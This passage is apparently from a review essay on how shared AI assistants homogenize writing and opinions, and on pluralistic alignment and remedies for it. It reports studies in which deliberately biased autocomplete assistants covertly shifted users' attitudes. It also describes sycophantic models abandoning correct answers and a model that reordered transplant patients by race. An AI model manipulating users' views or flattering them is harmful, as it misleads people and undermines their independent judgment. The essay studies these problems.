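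With the single model, variety fell most when people copied the AI's answer. It fell less when they edited the AI's draft or had the AI finish theirs. When the AI only suggested ideas and people did the writing, stories were slightly less varied than unaided ones, while hypotheses were more varied. That last result differs from Doshi and Hauser's, perhaps because these participants could ask for new ideas as often as they liked.

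The mixture of models and personas produced more varied work than the single model in most of the settings. This supports the idea that a common source makes people's work less varied, but the experiment can't separate the effect of using five models from that of the personas. The extra variety also came from assigning models and personas at random, so it didn't reflect differences in what users wanted.

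Nguyen and colleagues also show how variety changes as more people adopt an AI. Let x be the share of people who use it, and choose two people at random. The chance that neither uses the AI is (1 − x)², the chance that both do is x², and the chance that only one does is 2x(1 − x). The average difference between two people's work is therefore

D(x) = (1 − x)²·D₀ + x²·D₁ + 2x(1 − x)·D₀₁

where D₀ is the average difference between two pieces of unaided work, D₁ is the difference between two pieces made with AI, and D₀₁ is the difference between one of each.

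Suppose, with invented numbers, that D₀ is 1, D₁ is 0.7 and D₀₁ is 0.9. Variety then falls by 2% if a tenth of people use the AI, 12.5% if half do and 30% if everyone does. If AI-assisted work is instead very different from unaided work, so that D₀₁ is 1.1 and D₁ is 0.9, variety rises by 2.5% when half of people use the AI but falls to 10% below its original level when everyone does. Several curves in the mixture experiment also peaked at partial adoption. A study of early users might therefore find little harm, or even a benefit, from a tool that would reduce variety if everyone used it.

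The researchers simulated these curves by mixing work from people with and without AI in different proportions. Nobody in the experiment chose whether to use AI. In real life, early adopters may differ from other people, and people read and imitate one another's work.

### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, gave people either one general assistant or two with different roles. Participants spent about five minutes writing a creative essay and about five on an argumentative one. Those with one assistant got Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 at random, and those with two got both. In the pair, one assistant focused on imagination and the other on structure for the creative essay. For the argumentative essay, one raised objections and the other checked logic and evidence. The assistants commented on the writing in messages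 of up to 50 words instead of continuing the text.

The researchers then had a model extract the main points of each essay and measured their embedding similarity. The average similarity was 0.735 for people who wrote alone, 0.748 for those with one assistant and 0.737 for those with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), which suggests that an AI can make people's ideas more alike even when it mostly gives advice. The difference between one assistant and two was not quite significant (p = 0.065), so the evidence that two assistants preserved more variety than one is weak.

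If the pair did preserve more variety, having more sources probably wasn't the reason. Everyone with two assistants had the same two models, while any two people with a single assistant had the same model only about half the time. If sharing a model were the main cause of similarity, essays written with two assistants should have been at least as alike as those written with one. The different roles may have helped, since one assistant's objections could lead writers in different directions. People may also have relied less on the pair, since they reported feeling overwhelmed or confused more often and found a single assistant more helpful. To isolate the effect of a common source, researchers could keep the assistant's role the same and change only the number of models used across the whole group.

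Another problem is that 41% of the people recruited did not produce usable essays, probably in part because automated agents now take part in online studies. If some of the people who supposedly wrote alone used AI, the true effect of AI help could be larger than the measured effect.

### How the instructions change the result

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, tested whether the wording of a request matters. They had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college, using three different requests for each essay. The first was to improve the essay, the second was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and make the links between paragraphs clearer, and the third was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way. GPT-5 then scored every version on several scales from 1 to 5. The table shows how much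 the variance of the scores changed.

| What GPT-5 scored | "Improve" | Strengthen the argument | "Rewrite in your own way" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between sentences and paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% (not significant) | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

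The clearest example of revision making essays alike is in how well their paragraphs connect. The researchers divided the original essays into three equal groups by this measure. The groups averaged 2.09, 2.92 and 3.49 before GPT-5-mini revised them, and 4.07, 4.09 and 4.12 afterwards. All three averages rose, but the weakest essays gained most, so nearly all of the difference between the groups disappeared. Most teachers would probably welcome that convergence in paragraph links, but not in originality of structure, where the most original essays became more conventional.

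More surprisingly, the variance in depth of argument nearly doubled under the specific request but halved under the vague ones. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and isn't inherent to it. But a depth score measures how far an argument is developed, not its content. The specific request included an instruction to add counterarguments to every essay, and the model could have added the same ones to hundreds of essays without reducing the variance of any score. Detecting an effect on the range of ideas would require comparing the arguments themselves.

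No students used AI in this study, so it tests only a rewriter, as the earlier experiments on polishing did. A student who reads the revised essay may reject some changes, or learn from them and use the same structure next time.

An AI can also help by asking questions instead of supplying text. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after a model asked questions about them. Questions draw out information that only the user has, while suggestions may give many users the same content. But in the same research, ideas also stayed fairly varied with an ordinary model that had no guiding system prompt, possibly because some participants strayed from the task.

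### Can an assistant change what its users believe?

The experiments on opinions use assistants that researchers deliberately biased. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes one by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant biased for or against social media. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's bias, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

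Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, 2024). The writing topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the writing task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the AI's position, and most hadn't noticed that its suggestions were biased.

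Telling participants before the task that the AI would be biased, or afterwards that it had been, did not protect them. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". A company could introduce a similar bias with a line in a shared system prompt. If the result carries over to real products, disclosing the prompt would let users see the bias but might not stop it from influencing them.

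If an assistant moves each person's opinion a tenth of the way towards its own position, the difference between any two people shrinks by a tenth, so the variance of opinions falls by 19% (0.9² is 0.81). If it moves everyone's opinion the same distance in the same direction, their opinions don't become more alike, and the same is true of a model's answers. We can't tell which of these happened from the average shift alone.

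Whether opinions become more alike also depends on how many different assistants people use. If everyone used the same one, their opinions would all move in the same direction, but if half the population used an assistant that favoured the death penalty and half used one that opposed it, opinions could move further apart. The experiments show that a biased assistant can shift opinions, but not how much ordinary chatbots shift them without instructions to take a side.

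### Writers from different cultures

A default that suits one group of writers may draw others towards it. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested this with 118 people in India and the United States, who wrote about topics from their own culture with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style and saved Americans more time than Indians.

This is closer to a loss of user-specific variation than most of the evidence on creativity, because it concerns a known difference between the writers. It also resembles the model by Castro and colleagues, in which users far from the default either put in more effort or accept a result that suits them less. An Indian writer who corrects every suggestion about food or festivals keeps her own version but gains less from the tool. However, a tool could reduce the difference between two countries' writing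 while leaving writers within each country as different from one another as before.

### How much of this lasts?

Some evidence suggests that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis found signs that the similarity carried over to a new creative task, but Dolan notes that it included only a few studies that tested this, so the result is tentative. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhou and colleagues that also found that homogenization persisted after people lost access to AI help.

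No published study seems to have measured how long a biased writing assistant's effect on opinions lasts. The nearest evidence comes from people who talked to an AI that was trying to persuade them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. In two of the studies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

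In these results, a single conversation has little lasting effect, which is reassuring if someone uses an assistant only once. But many people write with AI every week, so the effect of one conversation may not have faded before the next. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later. The total shift would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is doubtful because people may run out of new arguments to hear.

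There are other reasons to doubt the larger fears. In most of the experiments, paid participants write for a few minutes about a topic they didn't choose. They have little reason to make the work their own, so they may accept suggestions they would reject when writing a toast for their sister's wedding. The average effect is also small, and de Rooij and Biskjaer say it does not show a loss of individual creativity.

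People may also react against AI. Design Observer (2026) describes studies in which people strongly disliked images they believed an AI had made. Designers and writers who want to please such an audience have a reason to avoid anything that looks or sounds like AI. This could preserve some variety, but only where people recognise the signs. Readers can learn to spot stock phrases, but a missing argument is much harder to notice.

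Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution, argues that culture is resilient. Some of the evidence fits this view, including the unchanged phrases in Padmakumar and He's essays and the fading of opinion shifts. People also get ideas from families, books and colleagues, which don't all change when a company updates its chatbot. The argument is weaker if those sources begin to rely on the same AI, because a colleague who reads a draft may then make the same suggestion as the chatbot. Sourati and colleagues also found that writing has become more uniform since 2022, which suggests that this resilience may have limits.

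### What a study over several years would need

Comparisons of writing from before and after ChatGPT can cover years and many people. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants to test whether AI makes wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. Studies like this can detect a change in real writing with real consequences, but essay questions, who applies and other things also change over the same years. These studies also can't show whether an applicant thinks differently or has just pasted in a paragraph.

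An experiment could answer this question by following the same people over time. Researchers would collect several pieces of writing from each person at the start, record their opinions and tastes, and repeat this every few months, both with and without AI. If only the assisted work became more alike, the cause would be the AI's text. If the work people did without AI also became more alike, their own habits would have changed.

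A study could test the effect of a shared source by giving everyone in some groups the same assistant and giving other groups a variety of assistants of similar quality. Assigning whole schools or workplaces would be better than assigning individuals, because people copy one another. A group that avoided AI for years would be useful but hard to maintain, and the researchers would have to check that its members had avoided it.

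The study would also have to be large. By a standard calculation, detecting an effect of 0.334 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 140 people per group. If only a seventh of the effect lasted, as with the persuasive conversations, the study would need 49 times as many, or about 6,900 per group. It would need even more if the researchers assigned whole schools rather than individuals. They would also need to keep the assistants fixed or record every update.

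## Should an aligned system preserve differences between users?

When a request has several good answers, there is a strong case for letting users' stated wishes decide which one they get. The case for acting on unstated wishes is weaker, because the system has to guess them. For facts and safety rules, the same standard should apply to everyone, though it may lead to different answers for people in different situations.

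### What the proposal requires

Under this proposal, when a request has several good answers, what users receive should reflect differences in what they want or believe. Answers should vary with those differences rather than at random, so people who want the same thing can get the same thing.

The proposal has a modest version and an ambitious one. Suppose a thousand people ask a system to write a toast, and 300 of them mention the tone they want. The modest version requires the system to give those 300 the tone they asked for, so no rewriter or system prompt may remove that request. The ambitious version also requires the system to find out what the other 700 want, by asking them or using what it already knows about them. Most of the objections apply mainly to the ambitious version.

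### Doing what each user wants

A system that ignores differences between users fails some of them at the task they gave it. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say that to be helpful, Claude should consider users' deeper goals and unstated standards as well as their literal instructions, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. For example, someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

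Training can work against preserving differences between users. Dhingra cites several studies in which common training methods averaged over people's preferences and produced models that failed to tell users apart. Suppose 60% of people prefer a solemn toast and 40% prefer a funny one. A model that writes one kind of toast for everyone gets the most approval by always being solemn, which disappoints the other 40%.

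Satisfaction surveys may not show when a system stops following users' wishes. In Castro and colleagues' model, a small bias in the default hardly changed average satisfaction.

### Keeping people's judgments independent

People who rely on the same source tend to make the same mistakes, which matters when they decide something together. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, helps show why. If 101 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

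Suppose an AI gets such questions right 80% of the time. Anyone who follows it becomes more accurate, but if all 101 people do, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 80%. Even if only 20 follow the AI, it falls to about 87%, because when the AI is wrong, those 20 votes are often enough to make the majority wrong too.

Real voters read the same news and talk to one another, so their errors are never fully independent and the 98% figure is too optimistic. An AI that was right 99% of the time would also be right more often than the crowd. The argument is therefore strongest where the AI is good but still makes a fair number of mistakes.

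People can also judge independently without getting answers tailored to them. An AI that agreed with every voter would leave the majority at 98% and teach no one anything. An AI that gave everyone the same evidence and let them weigh it themselves might make each voter more accurate while keeping their errors fairly independent. So protecting independent judgment may be a reason to give everyone the same balanced answer, even though following users' wishes is a reason to give them different ones.

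### Giving a group more ideas

A group may also benefit from ideas that most of its members would never have. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) points out that outliers in science suggest new lines of research and that a small group of "lead users" drives much product innovation.

Suppose a hundred people are trying to shorten hospital queues, and each idea has an independent 1% chance of working. If they try a hundred different ideas, the probability that at least one works is about 63%. If an AI steers them all towards the same ten ideas, that probability falls to about 10%.

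A system could also make output more varied by giving each person a random starting point, without knowing anything about them. User-specific variation is better than random variation only if people's own knowledge improves their ideas, which it often should. For example, a nurse knows things about her ward that no random prompt would supply, so an AI that builds on what she says may produce an idea that is unusual and practical.

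Rios-Sialer's other concern is representation. Some views are rare in a model's output because the training data underrepresents the people who hold them, and models tend to exaggerate whatever was already common. The loss then falls mostly on people who were already underrepresented in the data.

### Not knowing which values are right

Building one set of values into a system that a billion people use is risky if nobody can be sure which values are right. Askell and Carlsmith make a related argument about the world as a whole. They would rather start from roughly today's diversity and balance of power than risk a "less pluralistic and more centralized path", even one based on values that sound appealing now. Their reasons are uncertainty about what is good in the long run and concern for whether the process is fair, inclusive and legitimate.

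Their passage is about avoiding global catastrophe, so applying it to chatbot answers is a stretch, but part of the reasoning carries over. When people hold several different views, someone is likely to notice if the most common one is mistaken, and people have an alternative to turn to, though the variety doesn't by itself increase the share who are right.

However, being unsure about values doesn't mean treating all of them as equally good. A system that preserved every difference would preserve cruelty and prejudice too. Supporters can reply that the proposal covers only requests with several good answers, but even a developer who accepts a wide range of answers has to use their own values to decide which ones are good.

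### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values and views differ. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of it:

- An Overton pluralistic system presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
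- A steerable system adapts its answer to a particular view when asked to.
- A distributional system gives each view about as often as people in some population hold it.

Suppose 60% of users think the voting age should be 16 and 40% think it shouldn't. When asked about it, an Overton pluralistic system gives every user the same summary of both sides. A steerable system argues for the change if the user requests an answer from that point of view, and against it if the user requests the opposite. A distributional system argues for the change 60% of the time, regardless of who asks.

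The table shows the results if each user wants an answer from their own point of view. In the last row, the nine in ten users who don't state a view get the summary of both sides.

| Form | Spread of answers | Information about the user's view | Users whose answer takes their side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 0 bits | 0 bits | None (everyone gets both sides) |
| Distributional | 0.97 bits | 0 bits | 52% |
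| Steerable, everyone states a view | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits | 100% |
| Steerable, one in ten states a view | 0.57 bits | 0.10 bits | 10% |

Only the steerable system preserves differences between users, and only as far as users reveal their views. The distributional system's answers vary just as much as the steerable system's do when every user states a view, but an opponent of the change is more likely to get the case for it than the case against. Matching the population this way makes sense for a researcher simulating a survey, or for a series of pictures of "a person", but not for someone who wants advice. Its mix of answers also depends on whose views the developer decides to match, since another country might split 40 to 60.

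The same summary of both sides can still serve people who differ, because they can take different arguments from it and reach different conclusions. But this works only if the summary includes the arguments they would have found convincing.

### Facts and safety rules

Some answers shouldn't depend on the user. Someone who believes the moon landings were fake, for example, should get the same account of them as everyone else. The proposal allows for this, because it applies only where there are several good answers.

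Safety rules also have to be general. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of 1,000 people asking Claude which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Claude usually can't tell the curious from the malicious, so its choice amounts to a policy for all of them. Answering is the better policy because most of them are probably curious or trying to stay safe, and the information is easy to find. But Anthropic adds that Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million could misuse them.

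A simple formula shows how both can be right. If a share p of users would each cause harm h, and the rest would each gain a benefit b, answering is the better policy when

(1 − p)·b > p·h

If the chance that an answer leads to harm is one in a million, refusing makes sense only when the harm would be at least about a million times the benefit. That could be true of instructions for a biological weapon, but not of a warning about bleach.

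The same rule can still give users different answers when they provide different context. In Anthropic's example, Claude should tell people how to whittle a knife, but not a user who says he wants to kill his sister with it. Claude should be more cautious about claims that make a request seem safer, because users can lie and Claude usually can't check.

### Treating like cases alike

Another objection is that answering users differently can be unfair. Two people with the same income and expenses should get the same tax advice, whatever their names are. Dhingra notes that businesses usually want reproducible answers and treat inconsistent replies to the same question as a failure. Some laws require records of how a system is used in high-stakes decisions, and a system that answers everyone differently is harder to audit.

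But two cases are alike only if they match in the ways that matter, and what a user wants usually matters. This suggests a test with two parts. First, a researcher keeps a user's stated wishes the same and changes only the name, dialect or ethnicity. The substance of the answer should stay the same unless the changed detail is relevant to the question. The model that reordered transplant patients after learning that the user was Black would fail this part. Then the researcher changes only the wishes, and the answer should change, which it wouldn't if the model gave everyone the same toast.

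Applying a single standard to everyone can also be unfair in practice. Dhingra cites 2025 work by Mire and colleagues, who found that the automated graders developers use in training penalize African American English.

Adapting to users has a fairness problem because it most helps people who can describe what they want. People who have little time or are writing in a second language may get the default output more often than they would like. Making preferences easier to express seems a better response than ignoring the ones people do express.

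### Flattery and isolation

Adapting to what users believe is riskier than adapting to what they want. Dhingra describes sycophancy, in which a model ends up agreeing with the user, and cites studies in which models abandoned correct answers during a conversation. A sycophantic model may preserve differences between users very well, because it repeats each user's own opinion back to them.

One remedy is to adapt the help to each user but describe the evidence the same way to everyone. A vegan and a hunter who both ask about iron deficiency can get different meal plans but the same explanation of its causes. This is harder when users ask whether something they believe is true. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may want a yes, but a useful answer depends on the plan.

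Isolation is harder to detect because it can look like success. If a news assistant shows users only articles that match their politics, results differ widely between users but hardly vary for any one user. Dhingra recommends this same pattern for open-ended conversation, but argues that recommendation systems should also offer unfamiliar options to avoid a filter bubble. A system that remembers its users could similarly narrow what each of them gets.

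User-specific variation therefore can't be the only goal. Users may also need some variety within their own results, including views they didn't ask for.

### Users who want the default

Many people don't want a personalized result. Someone writing to a landlord about a broken boiler may want the standard letter because it is standard. The modest version of the proposal is compatible with this, because a user who knowingly accepts the default is getting what they want.

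The ambitious version might annoy such people because its questions take time to answer. Askell and Carlsmith list asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple tasks as one way an assistant can be unhelpful. In the worked example of Castro and colleagues' model, about 61% of users did best by sharing nothing.

But users who have never seen an alternative haven't really chosen the default. A company could test whether they prefer it by showing a random sample of users two or three other versions and counting how many switch. If nearly everyone keeps the default, the similarity between their results probably reflects what they want. If many switch, the default was hiding differences in what they want.

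### What should vary depends on the task

Several of these disputes are easier to resolve if we consider what kind of request the user made. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight kinds and specifies which differences between answers are meaningful for each.

| Kind of request | Example | What can usefully vary |
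|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer it gives |
| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | The number |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method, but not the answer |
| Open-ended problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
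| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Elements such as tone, plot and genre |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

To check these categories, Jain and colleagues had 22 people judge whether pairs of GPT-4o's answers were meaningfully different. Half used their own judgment, and half used the definition for that kind of request. The two groups' majority verdicts on 105 pairs were closely correlated (0.90), so the definitions seem to match what people already consider a real difference. The researchers left out problems with checkable solutions because the participants weren't proficient in maths.

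AI models that judged the pairs using these definitions also agreed well with the people who hadn't seen the definitions, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The correlation was 0.78 for a measure based on embeddings and 0.63 for one based on shared words. The embedding measure did especially badly on questions with one correct answer, where its correlation was 0.43. But each kind of request had only 15 pairs, so the figures for individual kinds are rough.

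Jain and colleagues also used the categories to make answers more varied. A model first classifies the request, then gets an instruction about what to vary. It should vary things like the tone and structure for a riddle, but only the method for a maths problem, keeping the answer the same. If a company used this approach for everyone, a classifier that mistook a history question for creative writing could lead the model to vary the facts.

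The method increases the variety of answers to a request but doesn't match them to users. Dhingra's review comes closer to doing so by considering who receives the answers. It also sorts objectives, rather than requests, by whether they generally benefit from sameness (factual accuracy and safety) or variety (usefulness and fair representation). A single request can involve all four objectives, and Dhingra doesn't claim to settle the conflicts between them.

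### A drug dose, a short story and a political question

How much paracetamol a user can safely take in a day may depend on their health and weight. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams, but a user with liver disease or a very low body weight may need a lower limit, so giving everyone the same number could be dangerous. Yet nothing in the answer should vary according to Jain and colleagues' table. Dhingra's objectives of accuracy and safety give the same result, although Dhingra notes that leaving out details such as age can make a diagnosis less accurate.

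The medical standard should be the same for everyone, while the dose should depend on facts about the person, not on their opinions. Someone convinced the limit is too cautious should get the same number as an otherwise identical person who trusts it.

For a short story, both approaches favour variety, but what should vary depends on the user as well as the task. If the user asks only for "a short story", the system has no information about their taste, so the variety will be random unless the system offers a choice. A teacher who wants a story about a lost dog for eight-year-olds has specified the subject and the reading level but left the plot open. A parent who asks every night for another story about the same dragon wants the dragon to stay the same.

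When users ask about the voting age, an aligned system should give them all the same facts, for example that Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. It should answer an open question with a broad range of arguments, and there is little reason for that range to differ between users. But if a campaigner wants help with a speech, the speech should argue the campaigner's side.

The case is harder when a user mentions early in a conversation that she is a socialist and later asks whether the voting age should be 16. Giving her a socialist answer assumes that she wants one, but she may be asking to hear the other side. It seems better to give her the balanced answer and offer to argue the question from any point of view she likes.

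### Which differences are meaningful, and to whom?

A fixed list of tasks can't show which differences matter to the people affected. Rios-Sialer argues that AI safety research should treat homogenization as a central concern, and that variety means little until someone specifies which differences count. In the proposed framework, users, evaluators and affected communities choose the features they care about. Researchers can then measure how strongly a model's outputs concentrate on one version of each feature.

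Rios-Sialer had Claude 3.5 Haiku write love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. In some stories that began with "nurse and his partner", a plot twist made the nurse female. A male nurse who wanted a story about someone like himself would be unlikely to get one by default, however varied the settings and plots were.

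This is a useful addition to the task-dependent view because two communities can care about different features of the same story. But if they disagree about which differences matter, someone has to decide whose choice affects the default. It is possible to measure every feature that anyone cares about, but perhaps not to make the default vary in all of those ways at once.

The argument that homogenization could contribute to a catastrophe is less convincing. Rios-Sialer points to social networks, where recommendation algorithms narrowed discourse and encouraged echo chambers, polarization and, in some cases, violence. An echo chamber narrows what each person sees while groups move further apart. That is a reason to worry about isolation, but it doesn't show that giving everyone similar answers is dangerous. A more relevant concern in the same paper is that many small losses of variety could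 gradually add up until people find it hard to imagine alternatives.

### What developers commit to

In Anthropic's published aims for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith point out that Claude talks to a great many people at once, so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to help people reason well and to avoid "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views". On politics, Claude should by default be even-handed and not volunteer its opinions, but it should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked.

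This commitment concerns what people end up thinking, and it doesn't require Claude to give different users different answers. The even-handed default may make answers to political questions more alike, in the hope that people will reach their own conclusions. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, Claude should be Overton pluralistic by default and steerable on request.

Users can change some of Claude's defaults, for example by asking for crude language or harsh feedback. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude change others, such as turning off balanced perspectives on controversial topics to provide one-sided material for debate practice. A system prompt can therefore remove the even-handed default for everyone who uses a product. If a user asks whether there is a confidential system prompt, Claude should acknowledge that there is.

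OpenAI sets out its aims in a document called the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company's models should follow the usual hierarchy of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, partly "because we value human autonomy and intellectual freedom". An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda".

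The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules of that earlier version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Two of them are to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level rules, which a user can override. Later versions may differ in detail, but the approach is much like Anthropic's, with a neutral default and some freedom to depart from it. Neither company's passages set a target for how much answers should differ between users.

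These documents describe aims that models may not meet. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. In Pourdavood's test, Claude Sonnet 4 took nearly the same position whichever country the user wrote from. That model came out before the January 2026 version of the constitution, so the test doesn't measure how well the newer version works.

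Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) measured the values that Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations and placed them on four scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigor. It compared Claude models and languages. But two people who write in the same language can want opposite things, so the comparison can't show whether Claude's answers follow what each person wants. Testing whether Claude meets the aim of avoiding a "homogenization of views" would require asking users what they think before and after they talk to it.

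## How can a shared layer keep users' differences?

A shared layer can keep users' differences by passing on what they said or by getting more information from them. Many proposed remedies instead make answers vary more at random, which helps users only if they can choose among the results.

### Leaving clear requests alone

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open-source image generator, proposes that a rewriter should never do worse than leaving the request unchanged. The rewriter should pass clear requests on essentially as written and change only those that are vague, contradictory or hard for the generator to interpret, such as "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk".

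This rule preserves the differences users put in their requests and has almost no downside. But it does little for people who write short requests. In one of the report's examples, the rewriter turns "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" into a long description with a navy chalkboard background, a shopping cart and a rocket. Other people who type the same request may get the same chalkboard background.

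The rule is also not guaranteed to work, because the rewriter can misjudge whether a request is clear. An operator can limit the damage from such mistakes by also sending the main model the user's original words, which worked in Bu and colleagues' experiments with maths problems.

### Rewriting from a user's history

A rewriter that knows a user's past requests can use that user's tastes to fill the gaps in a new one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Tailored Visions* (2024), using about 300,000 image requests from 3,115 users of a website. They held back two requests from each user, had ChatGPT shorten them to the main subject, and then had it rewrite the short versions. In one condition ChatGPT saw only the short request, and in another it also saw the three most relevant of the user's other requests.

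| Request sent to the image generator | Overlap with the user's original wording | Similarity to the user's original image |
|---|---|---|
| Short version, not rewritten | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Rewritten without the user's history | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Rewritten with the user's history | 0.41 | 0.65 |

Rewriting without the user's history did worse than no rewriting, which the Boogu rule forbids. But Promptist, another rewriter that ignores the history, matched the personal rewriter on image similarity. The personal rewriter scored higher, at 0.68, only when its instructions included a worked example. The test may also overstate the benefit of personal rewriting, because people often try several versions of one request, and the rewriter could have copied details from another version in the user's history.

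Chen and colleagues also ran a live test with 247 users. Each request had an equal chance of being left unchanged or given a personal rewrite. Saves were 17.1% higher with the rewrite. Some of the gain might have come from rewriting itself, not personalization, since the test had no impersonal rewriter for comparison.

A rewriter that draws on each user's past requests can restore differences between users, because those requests contain information that the current one lacks. But the operator has to store them, and new users get no benefit until they have a history.

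*POET* instead learns from feedback during a session. It generates ten images, finds what they have in common, and has a language model write prompts that vary those features. For a request about an ancient artist, the images tended to show a bearded old man, so the new prompts asked for people such as a young Egyptian woman. This step doubled the average distance between images for the same request, from 0.24 to 0.48, but did not tailor them to the user. Users then rate the images and pick their favourite and least favourite, and the tool adjusts its next prompts to match.

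In a study with 28 people, the personalized version of *POET* satisfied users in 1.35 fewer rounds than a personalized version of an ordinary generator. Users were also 0.65 points more satisfied with *POET* on a seven-point scale, but the gap was almost as large (0.60 points) when neither system was personalized. The study therefore supports offering people varied options, but it can't show how much personalization adds.

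### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the sameness in models' answers to human raters used in training, who tend to prefer familiar text. Their remedy, which requires no new training, is to prompt the model for several answers and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. Software then picks one at random using the model's probabilities, such as 0.35 for one joke and 0.25 for another.

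In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, according to Zhang and colleagues. But asking for probabilities may add little to the diversity. Liu and colleagues later had GPT-4o give up to 50 answers to each of a set of simple questions. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 68.6% of the possible answers, and a similar prompt without probabilities covered 68.1%. Liu and colleagues' own prompt, which just asked for all the answers at once, covered 89.8%.

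It is sensible to have software make the random choice, because models often describe a probability distribution accurately but struggle to pick from it in the right proportions, as shown by research reviewed in *String Seed of Thought* (2025).

Still, this method, Liu and colleagues' router and the Prompt Expansion rewriter only add variety. They can't tailor outputs to each user because none of them uses any information about the user. If the product shows all five jokes and lets the user pick, the choice can restore differences between users, but the model has to generate more text and the user has more to read.

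### Changing what models learn

Developers can also train models to preserve minority tastes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) attributes part of the loss of diversity to the KL-divergence term, a standard training penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. When groups disagree, a model trained with this penalty gives the majority's preferred answer far more often than the majority's size would justify.

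Suppose 60% of people prefer solemn toasts, 40% prefer funny ones, and the original model writes both equally often. In the standard theory, training leads to

odds of a solemn toast = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so 98% of the toasts are solemn.

The proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, splits the penalty into two parts so that developers can control variety separately. In this example, the right setting would bring the share of solemn toasts back to 60%. This method reduces quality much less than raising the temperature to get more variety. But like the distributional system described earlier, it adds variety without matching the tone to each user. Only 52% of users would get the tone they want, compared with about 60% when nearly every toast is solemn.

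Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) addresses an earlier stage, in which people compare candidate answers to create the training data. The candidates varied less than people's preferences. If every candidate toast is solemn, someone who wants a funny one can only choose the best solemn one, and the data won't show that people disagree. Meta's remedy is to generate deliberately varied candidates. A model can then learn what people disagree about, but it still needs information about each user when it answers.

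One way to supply that information is to tell the model which group a user belongs to. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared this with training a separate module for each group, using 193 survey questions and ten groups, such as liberals, Germans and women. Without any group information, the model always gave the same answer on an average of 10 questions per group. That average was 9.8 when a prompt described the group and 2.5 with the trained modules. But the trained modules still answer for a group, so they don't help a liberal who disagrees with most other liberals.

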